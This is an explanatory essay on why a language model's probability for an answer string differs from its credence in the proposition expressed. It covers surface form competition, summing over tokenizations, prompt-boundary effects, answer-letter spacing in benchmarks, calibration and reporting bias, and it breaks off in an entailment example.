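# Probability of a string versus credence in the proposition it expresses

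## Two kinds of probability: over strings and over propositions

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. A credence is a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, that a proposition is true. Both are probabilities, but the model's probabilities are assigned to strings of text, not to the propositions those strings express. People who want to know how sure a model is of an answer still often use the probability of the string as a measure of the model's credence.

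*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) considers the question "What is the most populous nation in North America?" GPT-3 can answer it correctly with "USA", "United States", "United States of America" or, much more rarely, "U.S. of A." Suppose, for illustration, that the probabilities are 0.40 for "United States", 0.25 for "USA", 0.14 for "United States of America", 0.01 for "U.S. of A." and 0.05 for "Canada", with the other 0.15 spread over everything else. None of the four figures for the United States measures how confident the model is in that answer. The model gives the answer in one wording or another 80% of the time, so even 0.40 is too low, and 0.01 would make the United States a worse candidate than Canada. The paper describes such a reversal in GPT-3, which gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" but "U.S. of A." a lower one.

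Rephrasing the question can also change how probability is split between wordings. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a constructed medical example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" describe the same state of a patient. One prompt yields probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 for the two phrases, and another prompt with the same information yields 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the total for the urgent state is still 0.60. Experiments are needed to determine whether the total stays the same in real models.

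### Tokens, strings, sentences and propositions

A token is the unit of text to which a model assigns probabilities, often a word or part of one. A string is a sequence of characters, such as a written answer, whatever it means. A declarative sentence is a string that a speaker can use to state something, and what it states in its context is a proposition. The context matters because "It's raining" expresses one proposition in Oslo today and another in Lima tomorrow. Different sentences can also express the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997) gives the example of a German speaker who says the same thing by uttering "Schnee ist weiss" as an English speaker does by uttering "Snow is white". Propositions are true or false, and they are what people believe, doubt and know. A short answer such as "USA" is not a full sentence, but as a reply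 to the question above it expresses the proposition that the United States is the most populous nation in North America.

### How a model scores a string

Language models do not store a probability for every string. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and these probabilities sum to 1. The probability of an answer y to a question x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

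P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

By the chain rule, if "United" has probability 0.60 after the question, and "States" has probability 0.90 after the question and "United", then the two tokens together have probability 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54.

Strictly, 0.54 is the probability that the answer *begins* with "United States", since the model may continue with "of America". The probability of the complete answer is 0.54 multiplied by the probability that the model then stops by producing an end-of-sequence marker. If that probability is 0.74, the complete string "United States" gets about 0.40, and the remaining 0.14 goes to longer answers. The definition of a language model in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) includes this stopping probability. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) also distinguishes the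 prefix probability of a string from its probability as a complete string. The distinction matters below because only one complete string can be the output, whereas an answer that begins with "United States" may also begin with "United States of America".

Each factor is at most 1, so long strings tend to have very low probabilities. If each of fifty words has a probability of 0.8, the product is about 0.000014, as Keeling and Street (2024) calculate in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. Programs therefore usually add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes that some OpenAI and DeepSeek interfaces let users read these logarithms, but only for the sequence of tokens that the model produced.

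### Temperature, and what training does to the numbers

To generate text, a program repeatedly draws a token at random according to the token probabilities and appends it to the text. A setting called temperature, T, changes these probabilities before each draw. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 become 0.84 and 0.16 at T = 0.5, and 0.60 and 0.40 at T = 2. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1.

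Changing the temperature can change which answer the model gives most often. For example, one answer might have three one-token wordings with probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15 at T = 1, while a rival answer has a single wording with a probability of 0.35. The first answer appears in 65% of outputs at T = 1, but almost never near T = 0. A string's probability is therefore always relative to a temperature, but it would be odd to say that the model's credence in an answer changed because a user adjusted that setting.

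Developers train a base model only to predict text. Most then train it further on instructions, human preferences or other rewards, which produces a post-trained model, the kind behind chat assistants. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that the output probabilities mean different things after these two stages. A base model should match the frequencies of the text it learned from, while a post-trained model should give the best response. If a post-trained model has to predict the toss of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, its best response is always "heads". It can therefore give the string "heads" a probability near 1 and still have a credence of 0.6 that the coin will land heads. On their view, researchers who call this gap a failure of the model are comparing two quantities that should not be expected to agree.

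Experiments in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) support a difference of this kind. The researchers asked models to produce one outcome per call from a stated distribution, such as A with probability 0.70 and B with 0.30. OpenAI's GPT-4o returned A in all 200 calls, but when asked in a single call to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 0.70 and 0.30. To compare base and post-trained models, the researchers measured the total variation distance between the target distribution and the distribution of answers, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. In three model families, the base models averaged 0.19 to 0.20 and the post-trained models 0.34 to 0.54. In a fourth, OLMo-2, the distance rose at every stage of post-training, from 0.236 to 0.321, then 0.411, then 0.442.

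Raising the temperature does not help much. For some targets, GPT-4o's most likely token was more than a million times as probable as the next. Jang and colleagues calculate that restoring a 70/30 split from such a gap would take a temperature near 17, but the interface allows at most 2. The base models also sampled poorly, and all of them failed on both five-way targets. The task used distributions described in the prompt, not facts a model might be unsure about, so the distances do not measure confidence. The results do show that a model can report a spread of probabilities that its output probabilities lack.

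The usual test of probabilities is calibration. If a model is well calibrated, the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of each answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its probabilities don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Base models tend to be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is one token. Post-training often leaves models overconfident, a pattern that *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) traces through several earlier studies. Calibration is harder to test on open questions, because different strings can express the same answer. As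 Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) observe in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a model may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and good calibration on single tokens does not establish how confident it is that the answer is Paris.

A calibrated number is not necessarily a credence. Keeling and Street cite the worry that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person.

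### Credence and the axioms of probability

If someone is 80% confident that a certain possibility holds, their credence in it is 0.8. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most philosophers in the Bayesian tradition hold that credences ought to obey the axioms of probability. To state these, it helps to think of a proposition as the set of possibilities in which it is true. In plain words, the axioms are:

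- No credence is below 0.
- A proposition that is true in every possibility gets credence 1.
- If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the two credences.

One traditional argument for these rules uses bets. A person with credence 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that wins $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for a bet that wins $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets will pay out, so a person who buys both spends $105 to collect $100, whether or not the proposition is true.

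Two further rules follow from the axioms. Propositions that are true in exactly the same possibilities must get equal credence, because they are the same set. And if A entails B, meaning that A cannot be true unless B is, then B must get at least as much credence as A. This is because B is true in all the possibilities where A is true and perhaps in some more, and the credence those extra possibilities add cannot be negative. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) gives examples of language models breaking the second rule even when asked directly for the probability of a claim.

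The rule about equivalent propositions is an idealization. It requires credence 1 in every logical truth, however hard to prove, which no human achieves. Some philosophers also deny that propositions are sets of possibilities. They hold that propositions have parts that correspond roughly to words, so "Bachelors are unmarried" and "Brothers are male siblings" express different propositions even though both are true in every possibility. This dispute matters little for simple rewordings, such as replacing "USA" with "United States".

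### Two sample spaces

Every probability distribution has a sample space, a set of outcomes of which exactly one occurs. For a language model, the outcomes are complete strings. The output can be "USA" or "United States", but not both, and the probabilities of all complete strings sum to 1. For credences, the outcomes are ways the world might be. Propositions are sets of these outcomes, and the sets can overlap or coincide.

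Different wordings of an answer therefore share its total probability, so adding a wording can leave less for the others. If the total is 0.80 and there are four equally likely wordings, each gets 0.20; with a fifth and the same total, each gets 0.16. This splitting is called surface form competition. By contrast, a person who learns a fifth name for the United States has no reason to become less sure that it is the most populous nation in North America.

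The table shows a possible distribution over answers to "Where does Anna live?" next to one set of credences that obeys the axioms. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Answer | Probability of the string | Credence in what it says |
|---|---|---|
| "In Paris" | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| "In the French capital" | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| "In France" | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| "In Lyon" | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All other strings | 0.18 | – |

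The string probabilities break both derived rules if we read them as credences. Paris is the French capital, so the first two answers are true in the same circumstances, yet their string probabilities are 0.50 and 0.02. Living in Paris entails living in France, yet "In France" has less than half the probability of "In Paris". The credences add up to 2.65, which is fine because several of the answers can be true together.

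The middle column is faultless as a distribution over strings. People asked where someone lives usually name a city, and few of them say "the French capital". The outputs "In Paris" and "In France" are mutually exclusive, so 0.50 and 0.20 are coherent probabilities for them. The problem arises when someone treats these figures as degrees of belief about Anna. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) write in *Are Language Models Rational?* that "those probabilities are not probabilities of propositions". They still think that one can derive credences from them with a suitable bridge principle, which is a rule for determining a model's credences from its output probabilities.

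### Why the difference matters

Keeling and Street describe three ways researchers estimate a model's confidence: asking the model to state it, asking the same question many times and counting the answers, and taking the probability the model assigns to "True" after a statement. The second method estimates output probabilities by sampling, and the third uses them directly. One stated aim of this research is honesty. To judge whether a model reports its confidence faithfully, researchers need a measure of that confidence besides the report itself.

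Another aim is to catch errors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that systems in which models act without a human reader use confidence to decide whether to go ahead, ask the user or stop. If such a system treats the probability of one string as its confidence in an answer, it may reject a correct answer because the probability is split among many wordings, or act on a guess because post-training has concentrated nearly all the probability on one response. Few developers publish calibration results, which would help to judge this risk. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public documentation of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

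Getting something like a credence from string probabilities takes several steps. The first is to account for the fact that one string can correspond to more than one sequence of tokens. The next are to establish what the probability of a sentence measures, how different wordings split the probability, and how listing and labelling the options affects it. Adding up the probabilities of answers with the same meaning solves part of the problem, but answers can differ in precision, and both questions and answers can be ambiguous. It is a separate question whether the sums behave like degrees of belief. The other method is to ask the model directly whether a statement is true, which requires a rule for turning the probability of "yes" into a credence. Things with two names, and facts that a model has learned in only one direction, are a hard test for both methods.

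## One string, many token sequences

Several sequences of tokens can spell the same string. The tokenizer of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, splits "Tokens" into "Tok" and "ens", but "Tok", "en" and "s" spell the same word. A string's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that spell it. Researchers usually compute the probability of only one, the canonical tokenization, and report it as the string's probability. The two figures barely differ for common words but can differ a lot for rare ones. A separate error arises when a prompt ends in the middle of what would normally be a token.

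### How byte-pair encoding works

Most current models tokenize text with byte-pair encoding. To build the vocabulary, a program starts with single characters as tokens and counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a large body of text. It merges the most frequent pair into a new token, records the merge as a rule, and counts again, until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. To tokenize a new string, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merge rules in order of priority until none fits. The same string always gives the same result, called its canonical tokenization.

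*Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy vocabulary of six tokens: a, b, c, ab, ca and cab. Suppose the rules merge c and a first, then a and b, then ca and b. The string "cab" starts as c/a/b, becomes ca/b, and ends as the single token cab. But ca/b, c/ab and c/a/b also spell "cab", so the string has four tokenizations.

The number of possible tokenizations grows exponentially with a string's length. A string of n characters has n − 1 possible token boundaries, which allows up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ tokenizations. Real vocabularies lack many of the necessary tokens, but the number is still large. "Hello, world" has 78 tokenizations under the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The abstract of *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, a 2024 paper by Geh, Zhang and colleagues, has more than 10²⁶⁷ under Llama 2's vocabulary.

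### The sum over tokenizations

If T stands for a sequence of tokens, the probability of a string S is

P(S) = Σ P(T), summed over every T that spells S.

A model can output any of these sequences because it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above 0 at each step. Users see only the characters, so they cannot tell which sequence the model produced. The canonical probability is one term of the sum, so as an estimate of the string's probability it can only be too low.

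Researchers score only the canonical tokenization because that takes a single run of the model, and because they expect the other tokenizations to have negligible probability. Developers normally train models on canonical tokenizations alone, so the models are unlikely to assign much probability to the others.

Geh and colleagues prove that computing the whole sum is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. No known algorithm does that quickly for every formula. In the proof, they turn a formula into a string that begins with one "abc" for each variable. The vocabulary allows two ways of splitting each "abc", either as a/bc, which stands for "true", or as ab/c, which stands for "false", so each tokenization assigns a truth value to every variable. The string ends with one "d" for each condition in the formula. They then assume a model that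 gives each "d" a probability close to 1 if the earlier splits satisfy the matching condition, and close to 0 if they do not. Every solution adds almost the same amount to the sum, so anyone who could compute the sum could count the solutions.

This is a worst-case result about a specially constructed model. It is still possible to list all the tokenizations of a short string, as Chirkova and colleagues did for sentences of up to 25 characters. For longer texts, they estimated the sum.

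### Estimating the sum by sampling

Both groups used importance sampling. A program draws tokenizations of the string at random from a distribution Q, which the researchers choose. It divides the model's probability for each drawn tokenization by the probability with which Q produces it, and averages the results:

P(S) ≈ (1/K) × Σ P(Tₖ) / Q(Tₖ), for K draws.

The division corrects for Q drawing some tokenizations more often than others. Suppose the model gives cab a probability of 0.018 and ca/b a probability of 0.004, leaving aside the other two tokenizations. If Q draws cab 90% of the time and ca/b 10% of the time, the ratios are 0.018/0.9 = 0.02 and 0.004/0.1 = 0.04. Over many draws, the ratios average 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.022, which equals the true sum, 0.018 + 0.004.

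The estimate is most reliable when Q resembles the model's own distribution over the tokenizations of the string. Chirkova and colleagues therefore went through each text roughly word by word, scored the possible tokenizations of each word with the model, and drew one in proportion to its score. They took 30 samples for each text of 800 tokens. On the short sentences where they could also compute the exact sum, the estimates were almost always close to it.

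### How much the canonical probability leaves out

Chirkova and colleagues tested GPT-2 and BLOOM, a multilingual model, and reported the results in bits per character, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of a text's probability divided by its number of characters. A lower figure means a higher probability. The gap between the canonical and summed figures was under 0.5% for most kinds of text and reached about 2% for transcribed speeches. The table shows some of their results. Its last column, calculated from their gaps, shows how many times larger the summed probability of a 100-character text would be than the canonical one.

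| Text and model | Canonical, bits per character | Summed, bits per character | Gap | Factor per 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, GPT-2 | 1.1076 | 1.1026 | 0.45% | 1.4 |
| Twitter posts, GPT-2 | 1.9610 | 1.9303 | 1.56% | 8.4 |
| Transcribed speeches, GPT-2 | 1.0234 | 1.0029 | 1.99% | 4.1 |
| Transcribed speeches, BLOOM | 0.9022 | 0.9002 | 0.23% | 1.1 |
| French, BLOOM | 0.8001 | 0.7993 | 0.10% | 1.1 |
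| Basque, BLOOM | 1.2432 | 1.2269 | 1.31% | 3.1 |

The percentages are small, but they are percentages of a logarithm, so the ratio of the summed probability to the canonical one grows with the length of the text. At the Wikipedia rate, the summed probability of a 1,000-character text is about 32 times the canonical one. For a 13-character answer such as "United States", the same rate gives a factor of only 1.05, which would raise a probability of 0.40 to 0.42.

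Even that probably overstates the error for such an answer, because the gap comes mostly from unusual words. In the Wikipedia texts, the sampling procedure chose the canonical tokenization more than 99.9% of the time for 90% of the words, such as "larger" and "amphibians". It chose the canonical one less than half the time for only 0.7% of them, including "temnospondyls" and "brevirostrine". The tokenizer splits rare words into several short tokens, and that split has seldom appeared in the model's training.

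Newer models may have larger gaps. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) scored the first 4,000 bytes of a set of Wikipedia articles (a byte usually holds one English letter). For Llama 3.2 1B, counting the other tokenizations lowered the bits per byte from 0.76 to 0.64, or about 16%. Three other models showed similar drops. The researchers attribute this partly to canonical tokenizations that were not the most likely ones. The sample is only a page or two of text, and the models and estimation method differ from those of Chirkova and colleagues, so it is unclear why the two results differ so much.

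For individual words, the probability of the canonical tokenization can be far below the word's total probability. In Google's Gemma model, Geh and colleagues found that the canonical split of "tongueless", tong/uel/ess, has 0.474 of the total, while tongue/less has 0.518. Their most extreme example is "Hypnopaturist", where the canonical split Hyp/nop/atu/rist has 0.0004 of the total and Hyp/no/patu/rist has 0.9948. Scoring only the canonical split would underestimate that string's probability by a factor of 2,500.

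Cases like these matter when the answer to a question is an unusual name. Suppose "tongueless" and a common word each have a true probability of 0.20 as answers. The canonical score of the common word would be close to 0.20, but that of "tongueless" would be about 0.095. A researcher might conclude that the model favours the common word, even though the model would give the two answers equally often.

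### Why improbable tokenizations can still help pick answers

Geh and colleagues also tested whether the other tokenizations help a model answer multiple-choice questions. The usual method picks the option with the highest canonical probability. They instead estimated each option's summed probability, using 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. Llama 2's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, rose from 30.8% to 33.1%. Accuracy rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, but some gains were tiny. Gemma's 0.21-point gain on SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, amounts to about two questions.

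These gains do not show that the true string probability is a better guide to the answer. They appeared with fewer samples, while the estimated sum was still inaccurate. With enough samples, the sum came very close to the canonical probability and the advantage shrank. The researchers used the number of samples that worked best on a separate set of questions, which was seven for Llama 2 on OpenBookQA.

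A further experiment shows that the improvement came from the non-canonical tokenizations. The researchers scored the options once by their canonical tokenizations and once by all the others, rescaled each set of scores to sum to 1 across the options, and mixed the two. After rescaling, only the ratios between options matter. If one option's non-canonical tokenizations have a total probability of 10⁻⁶ and another's total is 10⁻⁷, they favour the first option by ten to one, however little they add to each string's probability. On OpenBookQA, the best mixture for Llama 2 gave about 98% of the weight to the non-canonical scores and reached 34.0%.

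So a model's scores can still separate better answers from worse ones when the answers are split into token sequences that appeared rarely or never in training. The non-canonical scores are extra, noisy measurements of how the model ranks the answers. They help in choosing an answer, but they barely change the probability of a string of common words.

### Removing the other tokenizations instead of adding them

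Another view is that non-canonical sequences are mistakes, since they never occur in the training data. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, propose setting their probabilities to 0. Their global method divides each canonical sequence's probability by the total for all canonical sequences. This preserves the ratios between canonical sequences but takes a lot of computation to do exactly. A local method needs less computation. At each step, it removes every token that would make the sequence non-canonical and rescales the probabilities of the rest, which changes the ratios somewhat.

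Both methods can only improve the model's fit to canonical text, and the measured improvements are small. For Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia articles, the average fell from 248.2 bits per text to 246.8 with the global method and 245.8 with the local one. The global method's reduction of 1.4 bits implies that only about 38% (2⁻¹·⁴) of the texts the model generates without a prompt are canonical from beginning to end. A single non-canonical token pair makes even a long text non-canonical. Geh and colleagues found that most of the non-canonical texts in their own samples were not English, and that a large part were code.

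Adding the other tokenizations and removing them give nearly the same result for a common word, but not for "tongueless". The sum is the probability that a user sees the word, and for "tongueless" it is more than twice the probability of the canonical tokenization. The global removal method raises all canonical probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between the probability of "tongueless" and that of a common word does not change. The sum is the right measure of how often the existing model gives an answer, because removing sequences describes a modified model.

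### The prompt-boundary problem

The way the prompt is tokenized can cause much larger errors than the way the answer is scored. A program normally tokenizes the prompt separately from the answer, so a token has to end where the prompt ends. If the tokenizer would have put a token across that point in the complete text, the model has to continue from a token sequence that never appeared in its training data.

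Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues give an example with GPT-2. After the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the", the model gives the token " one", with its leading space, a probability of 0.98. If the user types a space at the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" drops to 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the most likely continuation begins "ills of the world". GPT-2's tokenizer normally attaches a space to the word that follows, so in its training data a separate space rarely comes before "one".

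These figures cannot both come from one probability distribution over strings. By the chain rule, the probability that the text continues with " one" equals the probability of the space times the probability of "one" after the space. The probability of the space is at most 1, so "one" should have a probability of at least 0.98 after the space.

*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan, Amos and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified model to show how tokenization can distort predictions of the next character. The text consists of the letters A and B, and the tokens are A, B and AA. Suppose an A follows an A 60% of the time. The tokenizer always merges two As into AA, so in the training data the single token A never precedes another A. If the prompt is one A, a perfectly trained model gives a second A a probability of 0, although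 the true figure is 0.6. Where a token ends is evidence about the next character, so cutting the text at an arbitrary point gives the model false evidence.

### Character-level and byte-level remedies

Token healing, a common partial remedy, removes the last token of the prompt and requires the next token to begin with the removed characters. This works for the proverb, because the model can then generate " one". It fails for "Hello, worl", whose last token under GPT-2's tokenizer is "l". The most likely token that begins with "l" is then "l" itself, and the model generates "worlwide".

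The exact remedy is to consider every token sequence that spells the whole prompt, where only the last token may run past the end of the prompt. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues call this set the covering. The covering of "Hello, worl" has 36,608 sequences, but the one that ends with the token " world" has 98% of the probability. To find the probability that the next character is "d", the program adds up the probabilities in the covering of "Hello, world" and divides by the total for "Hello, worl". The covering can grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, so in practice the researchers keep only the most probable sequences.

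Phan and colleagues reduce the work by counting only canonical sequences. Their method improved results by 18% on coding tests in which a model fills a gap in a program. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster method, ByteSampler. Under byte-pair encoding, a sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens is canonical, so ByteSampler can discard non-canonical sequences early. It needed an average of 0.72 extra tokens of computation per prompt, whereas the full covering would have needed about 2 × 10³⁰. Both methods are exact except for the probability that the model gives to non-canonical sequences.

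### Unusual token boundaries in English and Chinese

Hayase and colleagues measured the effect of the boundary in two languages. They cut 100,000 English documents at random points and had OLMo2-1B, a small open model, predict the next character. They did the same for Chinese with Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Method | Correct next character, English | Correct next character, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 29.5% | 32.8% |
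| Token healing | 71.6% | 49.2% |
| ByteSampler | 81.6% | 52.7% |

The probabilities changed even more than the accuracy. Without correction, the English model scored 6.94 bits per character, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.8% for the character that actually came next. ByteSampler reduced the score to 0.87 bits, raising the typical probability to about 55%. The Chinese score improved from 5.47 to 3.43 bits, which raised the typical probability from about 2% to 9%. Chinese characters are harder to predict, so even the corrected probability is lower than the English one.

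Most of the cuts in the English prompts fell inside words, which users can usually avoid. Chinese has no spaces between words, and a token can include parts of several words, so a prompt that ends with a complete word may still end inside a token. Leaving out the final space does not help in that case.

Removing more of the prompt's tokens does not always help. One version of healing reached 76.3% in English when it went back two tokens, but only 75.4% when it went back four. Hayase and colleagues suspect that, with more text removed, the model often spells it with unusual tokens, which makes its next prediction worse. Together with the multiple-choice results of Geh and colleagues, this suggests that a model can still process text spelled with unusual tokens but predicts less well from it. The large failures occur when the prompt ends at a point that makes the right continuation look impossible.

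### A space before the answer letter

The same problem affects a standard way of measuring what models know. In many multiple-choice tests, the prompt ends with "Answer:", and researchers compare the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next token. The space before the letter can be part of the prompt, so that the token for answer D is "D", or part of the answer token, so that it is " D". The complete text is "Answer: D" either way, and published studies have used both conventions.

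*Mind the Gap* (2025) compares putting the space before the answer letter in the prompt with putting it in the letter's token. It tests 15 models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects. All 15 models were more accurate with the space in the letter's token, and the difference was statistically significant for 13 of them. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 61.5% to 63.9%. The choice also changed which model came first: Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9% with the space in the prompt, but Qwen led by 83.2% to 82.6% with the space in the letter's token.

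The study also measured calibration error. It sorted the answers into ten groups by the model's confidence, compared average confidence with accuracy in each group, and averaged the differences, giving larger groups more weight. The error fell from 2.58 to 0.50 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 7.40 to 1.74 for Gemma 3 4B. Three models became slightly worse calibrated, including Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, whose error rose from 3.91 to 4.87.

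Several variations, all with Llama 3.1 8B, help to explain the result:

- Numbers instead of letters removed the difference entirely. The tokenizer keeps a space and a digit apart, so the two conventions lead to the same tokens.
- A space before each letter in the list of options left a gain of 1.4 points. In this version the tokens in the list match " D", so a mismatch with the list does not explain the original result.
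- Five worked examples in the prompt left a gain of 1.9 points.
- Step-by-step reasoning before the answer reduced the gain to 0.5 points, which was not significant, but calibration error still fell from 6.36 to 3.75.
- Translated questions gave gains of 2.3 to 4.3 points in Spanish, German, French, Hindi and Chinese.

The effect was larger than that of reordering the options. Results on five other benchmarks were mostly in the same direction, and the largest gain was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B. The better convention is also the canonical one, because these models' tokenizers normally turn the end of "Answer: D" into the single token " D". The study covers only open models of up to 72 billion parameters, because most commercial services do not reveal the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

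### Which errors matter for a credence

For a short answer in common words, the choice between the canonical probability and the full sum makes little difference. Researchers can check this by adding up the canonical probabilities of a few complete answers. If the total is 0.97, all other token sequences share the remaining 0.03. The difference matters when the answer contains rare names or technical terms, when the model has seen little of the language, or when someone compares a short answer with a long one. In these cases, researchers can ask the question many times and count the written answers. This includes every tokenization because the count is based on characters rather than tokens.

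Repeated sampling does not correct a badly placed prompt boundary, because every sample starts from the same distorted prompt. A space at the end of the prompt can change a probability from 0.98 to almost 0, and the space before an answer letter can make a well-calibrated model look noticeably less calibrated. It is implausible that the model's opinion about a chemistry question depends on which token contains the space. Before treating such a probability as a credence, researchers therefore need to end the prompt where the tokenizer would end a token, or use one of the exact methods.

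Even a correct sum is still the probability of one string, not of an answer in all its wordings.

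## What the probability of a sentence measures

If a base model matched the frequencies of its training text perfectly, the probability of a sentence would be the chance that a writer of such text puts that sentence at that point. The writer has to express a certain message and has to choose these words for it, so the probability of a string s is

P(s) = Σ P(m) × P(s | m), summed over all messages m.

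P(m) is the probability that the writer expresses the message m, and P(s | m) is the probability that a writer who expresses m words it as s. The formula sums over messages because an ambiguous sentence can express more than one. For example, "She went to the bank" may be about money or about a river.

In the earlier example about Anna, "In Paris" had a probability of 0.50 and "In the French capital" 0.02. If there are no other ways to say that she lives in Paris, writers say so 52% of the time and choose "In Paris" in 96% of those cases (0.52 × 0.96 ≈ 0.50). Neither factor equals the credence that Anna lives in Paris, which was 0.80. The 0.96 reflects only how writers refer to Paris. The 0.52 is lower than the credence because some writers who know that Anna lives in Paris just say "In France".

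Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) use a similar decomposition in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* to study what language models learn about grammar. They add a factor for grammatical errors and count "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" as two messages, so each message has exactly one grammatical sentence. Their probability of a message, P(m), therefore combines both factors above. If errors are rare, the probability of a grammatical sentence is roughly P(m), and the probability of a sentence with one error is roughly P(m) times a small constant.

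An unusual message in good grammar can be less probable than a common message in bad grammar. GPT-2 gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. Similarly, a good model should give "Cordelia went to the store" a lower probability than "He went to the store" because few people are named Cordelia, but this difference is no reason to doubt that Cordelia went.

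Hu and colleagues tested their account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English or Chinese. When the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in a pair expressed nearly the same message, their log probabilities rose and fell together. The models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of pairs. When the researchers pooled the English sentences, a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency.

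Comparing two sentences' probabilities can test grammar when both sentences express the same message, but there is no such simple control for truth, because a true statement and its false rival express different messages. Their probabilities show which one a model gives more credence only if writers would be equally likely to make each statement, in those words, if it were true.

### Why true statements can be rare

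Writers often leave out what their readers already know. Researchers call the resulting mismatch between text and world reporting bias (Gordon and Van Durme 2013, cited in Wagner and Abend). Paik and colleagues (2021, also cited there) found that language models tend to describe bananas as green, probably because people seldom mention the colour of a yellow banana.

Suppose 95% of the bananas people write about are yellow and 5% are green. Writers mention the colour of 2% of the yellow ones and 60% of the green ones. Then 1.9% of all the bananas are described as yellow (0.95 × 0.02) and 3% as green (0.05 × 0.60). Of the bananas with a stated colour, 61% are green, and a perfect model of this text would reproduce that figure. Dividing 1.9% by 2% and 3% by 60% would recover the true proportions, but nobody knows these rates of mention for real text.

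People state obvious facts when asked about them directly. They will answer "yellow" if asked what colour ripe bananas usually are, so reporting bias should distort answers to questions less than it distorts freestanding sentences.

When a model answers a question, its probabilities still reflect disagreement among writers. Wagner and Abend give an example with figures based on a 2022 survey of American adults, in which 80% say that the Earth is round, 10% say that it is flat and 10% are not sure. A model that answered in these proportions would give "Earth is flat" a probability of 0.10, the share of people who hold that view. A model with access to the scientific evidence should have a much lower credence in it. Ordinary text is also not a fair sample of opinion, since some groups write far more than others and nobody reweights the text as a pollster would.

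### Recovering entailment from an ideal model

People mostly say what they believe, so the statistics of text contain information about meaning. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, prove that under strong assumptions this information is enough to work out which sentences entail which. Their theory distinguishes the probability that a text occurs from the probability that it is true. In the theory, each speaker has a complete picture of the world, and the probability that a text occurs, p, is an average over speakers with different pictures.

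In the simplest version, speakers choose at random, with equal probability, among all the sentences they believe. Then x entails y exactly when

p(xy) = p(xx),

which means that someone who has just said x is as likely to say y next as to repeat x. Everyone who says x believes it. If x entails y, they all believe y too, and choose it just as often. If x does not entail y, some of them do not believe y and never say it, so p(xy) is lower.

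For example, take three equally large groups of speakers. The first group believes that John has no cats, the second that he has one, and the third that he has two. The available sentences are "John has no cat", "John has a cat" and "John has two cats", and at each step speakers either say one they believe or stop. Speakers in the third group have three options because they believe both of the last two sentences, while the others have two.

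- "John has two cats. John has a cat." has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.037. "John has two cats" said twice has the same probability, so having two cats entails having a cat.
- "John has a cat. John has two cats." also has a probability of 0.037. But "John has a cat" said twice has a probability of 0.037 + 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.120, so having a cat does not entail having two.

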